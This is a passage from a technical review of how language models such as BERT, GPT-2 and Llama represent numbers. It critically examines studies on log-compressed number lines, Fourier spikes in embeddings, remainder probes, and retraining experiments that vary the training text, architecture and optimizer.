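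Cacioli also found logarithmic arrangements for durations from one second to one year and distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. Cacioli had no counts of how often these durations and distances occur in text, which limits what these results add. Representations of expressions in the same unit were more alike than those of equal amounts in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes". Since amounts in the same unit tend to be similar in size, shared unit words could produce much of the logarithmic pattern.

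### Compression without consistent behaviour

If the compressed line were an efficient code that the models use to judge size, models with the same line should compare numbers in similar ways, but they do not. Accuracy depended on the ratio of the two quantities in Llama and Qwen, but not in Mistral. Qwen was right 84% of the time. It needed an estimated 18% difference between quantities to compare them reliably, but the uncertainty range of 4% to 153% is too wide to show much about how human-like its comparisons are.

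Llama and Mistral both performed at chance when comparing durations or distances. They may have failed to convert units, since the questions mixed them. Cacioli had planned to test a single-unit version if this happened, but did not run it.

The layers with the clearest logarithmic line also had little influence on the answers. Cacioli moved Llama's hidden states along a direction that predicted log magnitude. At layer 5, this changed the probability of its answer by 2.8 percentage points, four times as much as moving them in random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic fit was best, the change was only 1.2 times as large as with random directions. The contrast was weaker in Mistral, where the ratios were 2.9 and 2.3.

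This intervention can miss ways of using magnitude that don't follow one straight direction. With 4,096 dimensions and only 26 numbers, many other directions would have fitted the numbers perfectly. Still, the result gives no reason to think the late layers compress the number line because compression helps with comparison. They might keep the line for predicting the next word, as Cacioli suggests.

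### Does the spread of the vectors follow frequency?

Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, used the same 26 numbers to test whether the vectors for large numbers are also less precise. The study measured how far each number's vectors in five different sentences lay from their average. This spread shrank with magnitude in all 16 upper layers of Llama, Mistral and the version of Llama without instruction training. Cacioli had expected it to grow, as noise does in animals' sense of quantity. The fitted exponents, between −0.031 and −0.046, imply a spread 19% to 27% smaller at 1,000 than at 1. Correcting for the average effect of each sentence reduced the difference to 3% to 6%.

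Cacioli concludes that text can produce the geometry of a biological number sense but not its noise. However, the efficient-coding derivation doesn't require noise that grows with the size of the number. Only an evenly spaced number line needs growing noise to produce Weber's law, so nearly constant noise fits efficient coding quite well.

The spread of a number's vectors across sentences correlated at about 0.84 with how often the number occurs. Cacioli suggests that common numbers appear in more varied contexts, so their vectors change more from one sentence to another. Frequency would then matter through contexts, which would connect the two rival explanations. But every number was tested in the same five sentences, so the spread measures how much context changes a vector, not how varied the number's contexts were in the training text.

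Rinaldi and Marelli inferred the opposite, that larger number words occur in more varied contexts. The word2vec vectors of these words had higher internal variance, which they took as a sign of many different contexts. Neither study counted the contexts. Counting the distinct words that occur near 7, 70 and 700 in OpenWebText would be a simple way to settle the disagreement.

### Comparing several corpora

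The theory also predicts that a model will have a less compressed number line if number counts fall more slowly with magnitude in its training text. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues tested this in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, using four documented training corpora and nine base models trained on them. They counted the integers from 0 to 10,000 in each corpus, fitted α, and measured compression along the main direction of the models' hidden states.

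Models trained on corpora with a smaller α had less compressed number lines, as the derivation predicts. Models with less compressed lines were also better at comparing numbers. Awad and colleagues call this evidence correlational, but it is the closest anyone has come to testing the prediction across training texts.

Four corpora are very few for such a test. Nine models give more measurements of compression, but models trained on the same corpus share a single α. If the four corpora were ranked at random, their rankings by α and by compression would match perfectly one time in 24. The models may also differ in size or tokenizer, and a better model might both compare numbers more accurately and have a less compressed line.

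The range up to 10,000 is also a problem because it includes recent years, which are much more common than other four-digit numbers. A corpus with many dates will have a smaller fitted α even if its quantities are no larger. The link that Awad and colleagues found could therefore come partly from differences in how often the corpora mention dates. Cacioli avoided this by stopping at 1,000, but compared only one corpus with models that had learned from other text. Neither study trained a model on text with altered number frequencies, so neither can show that frequency causes the compression.

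## What changes when the training text is altered

Released models differ in their training text, size, tokenizer and length of training, so a difference between two of them has several possible causes. Comparing them also can't separate the effect of a number's frequency from the effect of its context, because the two vary together in ordinary text. The numeral 100 is more common than 101, but it also appears in different phrases. Researchers can separate these effects by changing one property of the text and training the same model again. If the number vectors change by more than they would between two training runs on the unaltered text, the altered property is the cause.

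Fu and colleagues ran a series of such experiments in *Convergent Evolution*. They trained Transformers with about 300 million parameters, the same type of network as BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on 10 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The Llama 3 tokenizer they used has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, so each of these numbers has its own input embedding. It splits longer numerals into pieces of up to three digits.

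### Two measurements

Fu and colleagues measured two properties of the thousand embeddings. The first was the Fourier spectrum, where a spike at period 10 means the embeddings contain a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. The second was mod-T separability, or whether a linear probe can predict a number's remainder after division by T from its embedding. For T = 10 the remainder is the last digit, so the probe has to put 72 in the same group as 2, 12 and 562.

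Guessing is right half the time for odd and even numbers but only a tenth of the time for last digits. To make the scores comparable, Fu and colleagues converted accuracy to Cohen's κ:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

κ is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe. A probe that gets 55% of last digits right has a κ of 50%.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose the text contains "The bridge is 72 metres long and 9 metres wide." Fu and colleagues changed the training in these ways:

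- **Swapped numbers.** The words stay in place, but the numbers come from another document, in their original order. With numbers from a recipe, the bridge might be 350 metres long and 20 metres wide.
- **Random numbers.** A random draw replaces each number, with probabilities that match the overall frequencies. Every number stays as common as before, but nothing around it gives any information about it.
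- **Few numbers at a time.** The model reads the original text in segments that contain at most one, two or eight number tokens, and it can't use anything outside the segment.
- **Short context.** The model sees windows of 2, 4, 8 or 64 tokens instead of 1,024.

Only the first two alter the text. The others limit how much of it the model can use at once, which has much the same effect as training on very short documents.

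| Training | κ for the last digit | Last digits read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% | 86.9% |
| At most eight numbers per segment | 77.2% | 79.5% |
| 64-token context | 72.0% | 74.8% |
| At most two numbers per segment | 53.0% | 57.7% |
| 8-token context | 51.7% | 56.5% |
| 4-token context | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| One number per segment | 45.0% | 50.5% |
| 2-token context | 40.6% | 46.5% |
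| Swapped numbers | 28.8% | 35.9% |
| Random numbers | Chance | About 10% |

The accuracies in the last column follow from the formula for κ.

With random numbers, the probe predicted the last digit no better than chance, so the frequencies alone did not make it readable from the embeddings. Swapping the numbers left only their order to learn from, such as 13 often following 12, and κ reached 28.8%. With one number per segment, the model could learn only from the surrounding words, and κ was 45.0%. The original text offers both sources of information and gave a much better result than either alone.

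Even the 2-token window, in which the model predicts each token from just the one before it, gave 40.6%, so some of the information must come from a number's immediate neighbours. Fu and colleagues did not identify which phrases provide it.

The experiments don't fully separate the effect of removing words from the effect of removing other numbers. A segment with only one number is also short, so part of the drop from 85.4% to 45.0% may come from losing words. Each segment is also limited to one number token, not one whole numeral. A numeral such as 83621 is split into two tokens, which the model can't see together under this limit. Some of what Fu and colleagues call interaction between numbers may therefore be interaction between pieces of the same number.

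### What the scores for other remainders add

With the original text, κ was 96.1% for odd versus even, 63.5% for division by 5 and 34.9% for division by 4. It was near chance for division by 3, 7 and 9.

Parity alone could account for most of the score for 4. A probe that detected only whether a number was odd or even would narrow the four possible remainders to two and be right half the time, a κ of 33.3%. The embeddings therefore show almost no sign of the tens digit, which also affects the remainder after division by 4.

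A number's last digit determines its remainder when divided by 5, so converting the last digits predicted by the other probe would give a κ of at least 83%. The direct probe scores lower because it has to group numbers ending in 3 with those ending in 8, which is hard for a linear formula if the embeddings keep them far apart. κ therefore measures how easily a linear formula can extract the information from the embeddings, and a low value doesn't prove that the information is missing.

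GPT-2 does better than these models. Fu and colleagues tested 819 numerals in its small version and found a κ of 99.9% for the last digit and 64.5% for division by 4, well above what knowing only whether a number is odd or even would give. The embeddings must also carry some information about the tens digit. Fu and colleagues did not test BERT or RoBERTa.

### Spikes without a model

The Fourier spectra hardly changed between these runs. Every model had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, including the one trained on random numbers, whose training text contained no information about a number except how common it was.

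Fu and colleagues then left out the model. They represented each number from 0 to 999 only by its frequency in the training text, applied the Fourier transform to those frequencies, and found the same spikes.

The surplus of round numbers is enough to produce the peaks in the Fourier transform. In a simplified list, every multiple of ten below 1,000 is marked 1 and all other numbers are marked 0. The transform of this list has power equal to 10 at periods 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2, and no power at the frequencies in between.

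Training can put these frequencies directly into the embeddings. Fu's models, like GPT-2, use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score candidates for the next token. A common number needs a higher score than a rare one in most contexts, so their vectors have to differ even if nothing else distinguishes the two numbers.

Frequency is of little use for finding a number's last digit. It can't separate numbers ending in 3 from numbers ending in 7, since neither group is round. It doesn't even reliably identify multiples of ten, because 900 is rarer than 7. A probe on the raw frequencies did no better than chance.

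Frequency can therefore produce the spikes, but a readable last digit requires context. In ordinary training the two appeared together and grew gradually, so someone studying a single model could easily have concluded that the spikes made the digit readable.

Zhou and colleagues showed that the spikes in GPT-2 XL come from training on ordinary text, but the frequency of round numbers in that text could produce them even if the model did not represent digits. The probe is better evidence that GPT-2 represents last digits.

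The random-number run also shows a gap in the theory by Karkada and colleagues, in which frequency cancels out and only shared contexts shape the vectors. The theory predicts no pattern for numbers with completely random surroundings. The spikes show that the embeddings of a real language model also reflect frequency.

None of the runs changed how common each number was, so the results show that these frequencies are enough to produce the spikes but not that they are necessary. If all numbers were equally common, the contexts they appear in might still produce spikes, for instance because prices often end in 9 and estimates in 0.

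### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues also proved that spikes and readable remainders can come apart. Their theorem uses Φ_T, the total power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T and so on up to (T − 1)/T. For T = 10, this is the power of everything in the embeddings that repeats every ten numbers. The theorem has two parts:

1. If Φ_T is zero, no linear probe can read the remainder after division by T better than chance.
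2. Φ_T can be as large as one likes while no linear probe does more than slightly better than chance.

A small example illustrates the second part. Let the embedding of each number from 0 to 99 be a single value, the sum of its two digits:

e(n) = last digit + tens digit.

The numbers 5, 14, 23, 32, 41 and 50 then all have the same embedding, 5. Each ends in a different digit, so a probe that receives a 5 can be right about only one of them. The same is true of each of the 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18, so no probe of any kind can get more than 19 of the 100 numbers right. For the numbers up to 999, if the number formed by the digits before the last is added to the last digit, the limit falls to 10.9%, barely above guessing.

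Yet the embedding has a clear spike at period 10. In the example with 100 numbers, the power there is 262, compared with about 3 and 2 at the neighboring frequencies. The power would also be 262 if the embedding were the last digit alone.

The spike remains because it depends only on the average embedding for each last digit. Numbers ending in 3 have embeddings from 3 to 12, which average 7.5, and those ending in 4 average 8.5. Adding the tens digit raised every average by 4.5 and left the gaps between them unchanged. But it also spread each group over ten values, so neighbouring groups overlap almost completely.

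Fu and colleagues use a more general version, in which the last digit has weight A and the rest of the number has weight B. For numbers up to 999 with A = 5, a linear probe is nearly perfect when B = 0.03 and close to chance when B = 31, although the power at period 10 is the same in both cases.

However, high power does not always produce a visible spike. With A = 1 and B = 10, the embedding is the number itself. For the numbers up to 99, its power at period 10 is again 262, but the neighbouring frequencies have powers of 321 and 218, so period 10 does not stand out. The sum of the two digits is a better illustration because its spike is clear.

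Fu and colleagues state the first part of the theorem slightly too strongly. If the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 have the embeddings −1, 0, 1 and 0, the embeddings of the even numbers average 0, as do those of the odd numbers, so Φ₂ is zero. But a rule that calls every embedding above 0.5 even, and all others odd, gets three of the four right. The statement does hold for logistic regression, the type of probe they trained, which would assign equal probabilities to odd and even here. Their experiments are therefore unaffected.

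### Learning to add

Fu and colleagues then trained both the original model and the random-number model on additions with six and nine digits, and the original model learned much faster.

They take this as a sign that readable remainders may help with arithmetic. But the two models differ in much more than their remainders. Training on random numbers teaches a model that a number is unrelated to the text before it, whereas in addition the answer depends on that text. A comparison with the swapped-number model would have been more informative, since its embeddings contained weak but real information about the last digit.

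### Scientific notation and the sizes of objects

Another way to alter the training text is to rewrite its numbers without changing what they mean. *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?*, by Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), introduces NumBERT, which has the same design as small BERT. It was trained on the same Wikipedia and book text as BERT, but with every number in a form of scientific notation. For example, 314.1, which is 3.141 × 10², becomes 3141, a special exponent marker, and 2.

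The researchers tested how models represent objects rather than numbers. They wanted to know whether a model's vector for a sentence such as "The dog is heavy" encodes how much dogs weigh. Their reference data recorded which measurements accompany which nouns on the web. A linear probe had to predict how an object's recorded masses, lengths or prices were distributed over twelve powers of ten, rather than a single value, because a word like "crane" can mean a bird or a machine.

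The table gives two scores for each kind of measurement. Accuracy is the share of objects for which the probe's most likely power of ten was correct. Earth mover's distance measures how far the predicted probabilities would have to move along the scale to match the true ones, so lower is better and small errors raise the score less than large ones.

| | Lengths | Masses | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
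| Same prediction for every object | 24%, 0.077 | 15%, 0.076 | 24%, 0.057 |
| word2vec | 30%, 0.079 | 26%, 0.082 | 26%, 0.063 |
| ELMo | 43%, 0.055 | 36%, 0.061 | 37%, 0.051 |
| BERT | 42%, 0.056 | 33%, 0.062 | 33%, 0.054 |
| NumBERT | 40%, 0.052 | 32%, 0.057 | 32%, 0.051 |
| Rough upper limit on accuracy | 57% | 54% | 48% |

BERT's results were about halfway between the simple baseline and the upper limit for lengths and masses, and somewhat closer to the baseline for prices. BERT learned this by predicting words, so a model can evidently learn the sizes associated with nouns from the numbers near them in ordinary text.

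Scientific notation lowered accuracy by one or two points but improved the earth mover's distance in all three columns. Zhang and colleagues consider the distance more reliable, though they point out that the conclusion depends on which measure is used. NumBERT also did better than BERT on two further tests. In comparisons of two things by size, weight and other properties, its accuracy was 76%, compared with 71% for BERT. For the prices of consumer products, the researchers trained new probes with narrower price ranges. NumBERT's probe predicted the right range 18% of the time, compared with 14% for BERT's.

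The gains are small, and it's hard to say what caused them because the new notation changes the tokens, their frequencies and their contexts all at once. For example, 72 and 7,200 now share the digits 72 and differ only in the exponent, while 72 and 85 share an exponent.

The amount of training is also unclear. The paper reports about 40 passes over the text, but its stated settings (a million steps, each with 64 sequences of up to 128 tokens) give at most 8 billion tokens, or two to three passes. If the BERT in the table was Google's original, it had far more training than NumBERT, and the comparison understates how much the notation helps.

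Larger models may not need altered training text, since Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe on Mistral-7B that could recover a number's logarithm in either notation, at least in questions with fixed wording.

### No test of the frequency curve yet

Neither set of experiments shows why the number line is compressed. NumBERT's tests concern the sizes of objects, and Fu's concern remainders. Remainders don't indicate a number's magnitude, since 3 and 993 both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 10.

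The random-number model could still be useful here, because its training text contained the usual frequencies of numbers but no other information about them. If its embeddings formed a log-compressed line, frequency alone would be enough to produce one. Fu and colleagues have released models from their study, so this check may not require new training.

A full test would change how steeply number frequencies fall, retrain a language model and measure the compression. As of December 2026, no paper on arXiv seems to report such a test. Cacioli says a causal claim would require training on manipulated frequencies.

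The theory is more developed than the experiments. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, also derive the efficient-coding rule that each number gets space in proportion to its frequency. If large numbers were more common than small ones in an altered text, the upper end of the number line would therefore be more spread out than the lower end.

But Wu and colleagues also found that real models only partly follow this ideal of a single scale. They tested 17 models, which did not include BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2. In all 17, some neurons became steadily more or less active as numbers grew, as a single scale would require, but others were most active for a number in the middle of the range. In Llama, Phi and Mistral, many of the neurons that responded most strongly to magnitude were of this second kind. A retraining experiment that measured only one direction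 could miss changes in these neurons.

Some researchers have varied frequencies in other kinds of network:

- *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) trained small Transformers on 100 different orderings of the same items and changed only how unequal the frequencies of the orderings were. Seeing a few orderings again and again favoured a stored arrangement of the items. More varied training favoured working out the order from the examples in the prompt.
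- *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents* (2026) trained pairs of networks to tell each other how many objects were in a picture. The frequencies of the quantities were equal, rising or falling. Falling frequencies made the task hardest, but the form of the messages showed no clear relation to frequency.
- *A Deep Neural Network for Finger Counting and Numerosity Estimation* (2019) compared equal frequencies with frequencies that fell as 1/N², and examined the network's answers for each quantity.

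The first of these experiments shows that the shape of a frequency curve can change the kind of representation a Transformer uses. But its items were not numbers, and the other two studies did not use language models, so none of the three shows whether a steeper frequency curve for numbers produces a more compressed number line.

To decide between efficient coding and shared contexts, an experiment would have to change how often numbers occur without making their contexts meaningless, as random numbers do. One way is to delete sentences that contain common numbers until the counts are closer together. Making the counts equal would be impractical because, with the frequency exponent of 0.77 that Cacioli measured, 1 occurs about 200 times as often as 1,000, so more than 99% of the sentences with a 1 would have to be deleted. But a partial change would be enough to compare the two explanations.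 The line should become less compressed as the counts even out if efficient coding is right, but stay about the same if shared contexts determine the spacing, as in the theory by Karkada and colleagues.

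## What changes when the model changes and the text does not

The retraining experiments in the previous section changed the text and kept the model. To find out how much the model's design matters, researchers have to do the reverse. Comparing BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 does not achieve this, because any two of them differ in at least two of these four properties:

| | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
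| Training task | Masked tokens, plus judging pairs of passages | Masked tokens | Next token |
| Attention | To both sides | To both sides | To earlier tokens only |
| Tokenizer | WordPiece | Byte-level byte-pair encoding | Same as RoBERTa |
| Corpus | Books and Wikipedia | The same, plus news, web pages and stories | Web pages, without Wikipedia |

BERT and RoBERTa share their main training task, but not their tokenizer, corpus or length of training. RoBERTa's training also hid different words in each pass over the text, as *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings* (2020) points out. RoBERTa and GPT-2 split numerals the same way but differ in task, attention and most of their training text.

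Hu and colleagues chose BERT and GPT-2 "to isolate the effect of training objectives", but this is the least suitable pair for that purpose because the two models differ in all four properties. The similar trends they found in both models are more informative than a difference would have been, because a pattern that appears despite all four differences probably doesn't depend on any one of them. The distance effect, which Shah and colleagues found in all three models, probably doesn't either.

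The published differences between the models are harder to interpret. In the similarity tests, the number line stayed fairly orderly in GPT-2's upper layers but broke down in the upper layers of BERT and RoBERTa. This could come from the training task, which BERT and RoBERTa share but GPT-2 does not. It could equally come from the text, since GPT-2's corpus is the only one of the three that leaves out Wikipedia and the book collection.

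RoBERTa's lead over BERT on everyday facts, such as how many legs a bird has, is a little easier to explain. The answers are common words such as "two", so the way the tokenizers split numerals is unlikely to matter. The lead probably comes from RoBERTa's larger corpus or longer training, but the scores don't show which.

### Several architectures, one corpus

Fu and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict the next token, using the same tokenizer and the unaltered text from the previous section's experiments. They could therefore compare architectures with the text, tokenizer and task held constant, which the released models don't allow.

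A Transformer keeps a vector for every earlier token and can use any of them directly, while a recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. Fu and colleagues tested three recurrent networks: the LSTM, from 1997, and the much newer Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, which update their summary by a simpler, linear rule. They also compared two optimizers, AdamW and Muon, which are rules for turning prediction errors into changes to a model's parameters.

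The table gives κ, the probe's score above guessing, for a number's last digit.

| | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM | – | Near chance |
| LSTM with residual connections | – | 39% |

Among the first three networks, the architecture made only a moderate difference. The best and worst were 8.7 points apart with Muon and 10.4 points apart with AdamW. Changing the optimizer alone changed the Transformer's score by 13.3 points. The Transformer ranked first with Muon, and Mamba-2 ranked first with AdamW. Replacing the numbers in the text with numbers from other documents had lowered the Transformer's score by almost 57 points. The scores are averaged over repeated fits of the probe, but apparently not over repeated training runs, so the smaller gaps may be partly chance.

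The optimizer's effect is surprising because AdamW updated the embeddings at the same learning rate in both sets of runs, and Muon updated only the weight matrices inside the layers. The number vectors must therefore have differed largely because the layers above them learned differently. Released models also differ in their training settings, so these are another possible cause of any difference between BERT and GPT-2.

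Two older methods, word2vec and PPMI, did much worse on the same text, reaching 29.3% and 27.1%. PPMI is a table of how much more often two tokens occur near each other than chance would predict, rather than a neural network. It is closely related to the quantity in the theory by Karkada and colleagues. A Transformer that saw only two tokens at a time had reached 40.6%, so the Transformer's advantage can't come only from longer context. It may come partly from word order, since the older methods usually ignore whether a neighbour comes before or after a number.

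### Residual connections

The LSTM's embeddings had a larger spike at period 10 than the Transformer's, but a probe could recover almost no information about remainders from them. Their Fourier spectrum closely resembled that of the raw number counts. The LSTM had apparently learned little about each number except how common it was. Reducing the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference.

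Adding residual connections did. In a network without them, each layer replaces the vector it receives:

new vector = f(old vector).

With a residual connection, the layer adds its result to the vector instead:

new vector = old vector + f(old vector).

BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 all have residual connections around their attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Adding such connections to the LSTM raised κ to 85% for odd versus even and to 39% for the last digit. The connections need no new parameters, so a lack of capacity can't explain the LSTM's original failure. Capacity could explain part of the remaining gap to the Transformer, because the LSTM had only 101 million parameters outside its embeddings, compared with the Transformer's 189 million.

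Residual connections probably help the training signal reach the embeddings. This signal starts at the prediction and travels down through the layers. If each of twelve layers passed on half of it, only 0.5¹², or about 0.02%, would arrive at the bottom. Residual connections add a path around every layer that keeps the signal at full strength.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Fu's networks use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score the next token. Training therefore also adjusts the number vectors directly at the top of the network. But the network learns about a number's context this way only if the last hidden state still contains information about it. Residual connections may also help, since they carry each token's vector upwards. Fu and colleagues did not test either mechanism.

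They did measure how the embeddings changed. In the original LSTM, the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit had 8,569 times as much variance in the most variable direction as in the least. Residual connections reduced this ratio to 1,048. A high ratio does no harm if the differences between last digits lie in directions with little variance. In the LSTM, they evidently lay in directions with high variance, so the groups overlapped, much as they did in the earlier example where each number's embedding was the sum of its digits.

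### GPT-2's own score

GPT-2 small scored a κ of 99.9% for the last digit, higher than all of these networks, and GPT-2 XL scored 99.4%. Size doesn't explain the small version's higher score, because it has fewer than half the parameters of Fu's Transformer. Both tests covered only numerals that have their own token, which are mostly the more frequent ones. GPT-2 was also trained on different text with different settings, so its higher score isn't evidence about architecture.

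All eight released models that Fu and colleagues tested scored at least 99.4% on the last digit, so it no longer separates released models. The models still differ on the remainder after division by 3, which depends on all the digits of a number. Both GPT-2 models scored at or below chance, while the Transformer Llama 3 8B scored 99.8% and the recurrent Mamba 2.8B scored 99.4%. Neither architecture is therefore necessary for learning this remainder, though Llama and Mamba also differ from GPT-2 in their training text.

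### Training only on addition

Fu and colleagues also trained Transformers only on addition, with no ordinary text. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits, and the tokenizer split them into pieces of up to three digits. Both optimizers produced the same spikes, and κ was almost perfect for division by 2, 5 and 10.

In the other version, every number and every sum was below 1,000 and therefore a single token. The Fourier spectra varied with the optimizer and the random starting values, and κ stayed near chance. One of the two AdamW runs suddenly began to solve new addition problems late in training, while the other never did.

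Fu and colleagues explain the contrast by what the model has to compute. In 483,621 + 204,500 = 688,121, for example, each number is split into two tokens. To produce the last token, 121, the model has to add 621 and 500 to get 1,121, then drop the thousand, which leaves the remainder after division by 1,000. That remainder also determines the sum's last digit and whether the sum is odd or even, so representing these properties helps the model. When all sums are below 1,000, the model never has to drop a thousand, and nothing in the task favours representing remainders after division by 2, 5 or 10.

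But the two versions differ in more than their tokens. The short one has only about 500,000 different sums, and the model trained on them about a thousand times, so they are easier to memorise. Fu and colleagues therefore trained on sums of six-digit numbers with two tokenizers. The model that received three-digit pieces learned the usual pattern, but the one that received most numbers as single tokens did not. This is better evidence that the tokenizer matters, but it also has a weakness. A separate token for each six-digit number requires a vocabulary roughly a thousand times as large, so training adjusts each number's vector much less often.

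The base in which the numbers are written matters too. Models trained on addition in base 10 learned remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, those trained in base 15 learned them for 3, 5 and 15, and those trained in base 16 learned none. Fu and colleagues point to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number's remainders for 2 and 5 determine its remainder for 10, so a model can solve the two smaller problems separately. 16 can't be split this way because its only prime factor is 2. But this does not explain why the base-16 model failed to learn parity, since two odd numbers have an even sum in any base.

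These results show that a tokenizer can shape number vectors even without ordinary text, but this effect probably contributed little to GPT-2's number vectors. GPT-2's tokenizer splits longer numerals so irregularly that sums in its training text would not have posed the same regular problem.

Zhou and colleagues found no spikes when they trained GPT-2 XL only on addition. But all their sums were at most 520, so every number was a single token. Addition with longer numbers might have produced spikes without any ordinary text.

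### Starting with vectors learned from text

The same study shows that the embeddings GPT-2 learns from text are useful for arithmetic. Trained from scratch on addition, GPT-2 small solved only 54% of new sums. Zhou and colleagues then gave it the embeddings of the released model, kept them fixed, and trained all the other layers from random starting values. This model solved every new sum in each of five runs.

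They attribute the improvement to the periodic waves in the embeddings. But the embeddings also contain each number's approximate magnitude, and keeping them fixed leaves the network fewer ways to memorise the training examples. A run with fixed random embeddings would help separate these explanations.

A causal experiment gives better evidence that the model uses the waves. Zhou and colleagues trained the released GPT-2 XL further on addition, after which it solved 99.7% of new sums. They then removed either the short waves (those with a period of about ten or less) or the long waves from the outputs of its attention heads or feed-forward blocks.

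| Removed from | Short waves removed | Long waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 78.4% | 99.1% |
| Feed-forward blocks | 98.1% | 35.9% |

Without the short waves in attention, the wrong answers were off by less than 6. Without the long waves in the feed-forward blocks, they were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still correct. The feed-forward blocks therefore mainly approximate the size of the answer, and attention mainly helps determine the last digit. These results come from a GPT-2 with extra training on addition, so they may not apply to the original model.

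### Are number vectors interchangeable between models?

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, make the strongest claim that the choice of model hardly matters, describing number representations as "almost perfectly universal" and "broadly interchangeable". They compared the input embeddings of eight autoregressive models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families, but did not include BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2.

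The first test checks whether two models represent the same numbers as similar, by comparing the similarities between number vectors in one model with the corresponding similarities in the other. In every pair of models, the similarities matched more closely for the numbers than for 1,000 random vocabulary entries, although the Phi models matched the others less well.

The second test ranks the Fourier frequencies in each model's embeddings by strength and compares the top k. If A and B are the sets of top frequencies in two models, the agreement is

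|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of frequencies that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in either. With k = 63, every pair of models agreed perfectly. But Štefánik and colleagues chose 63 because it was the highest k with perfect agreement, so the perfect score at that value is not a separate finding. What they did find is that the agreement extends so far down the ranking. A thousand numbers have about 500 frequencies to choose from, and two random sets of 63 would almost never match.

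The main spikes also appear in raw number counts, so if the training texts of the eight models have similar counts, that alone could explain why the models share many of their strongest frequencies. The first test is less open to this objection because it compares the whole pattern of similarities. But all eight models have a separate token for each integer from 0 to 999, so neither test distinguishes the effect of the architecture from that of the tokenizer and the text.

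Neither test shows that the vectors are interchangeable between models. Two models can have the same pattern of similarities but store it along different directions, in which case a vector moved from one to the other would be meaningless there. Štefánik and colleagues tested interchangeability only between layers of a single model, by training a probe on one layer and using it to read numbers from another. This worked very well in Llama 3.2 1B, except in the first and last layers. In six models, a probe trained on all layers but one also read numbers almost perfectly from the remaining layer when it was a middle layer.

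Residual connections seem to be the main reason the layers are similar. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the original wave pattern can pass through even when a component's output doesn't contain it. Inside a layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the output of the attention heads largely lost this pattern, and the feed-forward block restored much of it.

The later study left out models above 30 billion parameters for lack of hardware, so its sample omits the clearest known exception, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 that Kadlčík and colleagues had examined. The study is evidence that the number vectors of many recent autoregressive models strongly resemble each other, but it does not justify the word "universal".

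### Masked and autoregressive models on the same text

The most relevant comparison for BERT and GPT-2 would be between a masked and an autoregressive model trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. Such pairs of models exist, but no paper on arXiv seems to compare how they represent numbers.

Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, trained pairs of models with 17 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 2 trillion tokens. Each pair has a masked model and an autoregressive one, which differ only in their training task and the direction of their attention. The masked models were better at classification and search, and the autoregressive ones at generating text. A masked model with 400 million parameters beat an autoregressive one with 1 billion on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, although the larger model had received extra training on masked tokens.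 The training task can therefore have effects that neither greater size nor later training removes, at least on tests of language.

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained masked and autoregressive models on the same educational web pages in the same order, using the collection that Fu and colleagues also used. The autoregressive models learned faster at first, but the masked ones later caught up with or overtook them on most tasks. A comparison of number vectors could also depend on when in training it is made. The study did not test numbers, as its twelve data sets covered classification, word labelling, question answering and search. *GPT or BERT* (2024) trained models on different mixtures of masked and autoregressive prediction, but its four measures did not include numbers either.

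Both groups with matched pairs have released their models, so a first comparison would need no new training. Weller and colleagues also saved a snapshot every 8.5 billion tokens, which would show when any difference appears. But task and attention change together in these pairs, so the comparison couldn't separate their effects. The masked models also had to predict only 30% of the tokens for most of their training, while the autoregressive models predicted nearly all of them. A given occurrence of 72 was therefore a prediction target less than a third as often for the masked model.

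A masked model and an autoregressive model trained on the same text may still learn similar input embeddings for numbers. An autoregressive model learns about a numeral such as 72 from the words before it when predicting the numeral, and from the words after it when using the numeral to predict what follows. If the model uses one vector for both purposes, as GPT-2 does, that vector reflects the context on both sides. The models' hidden states for a numeral are more likely to differ, because only the masked model's can draw on the words after it.
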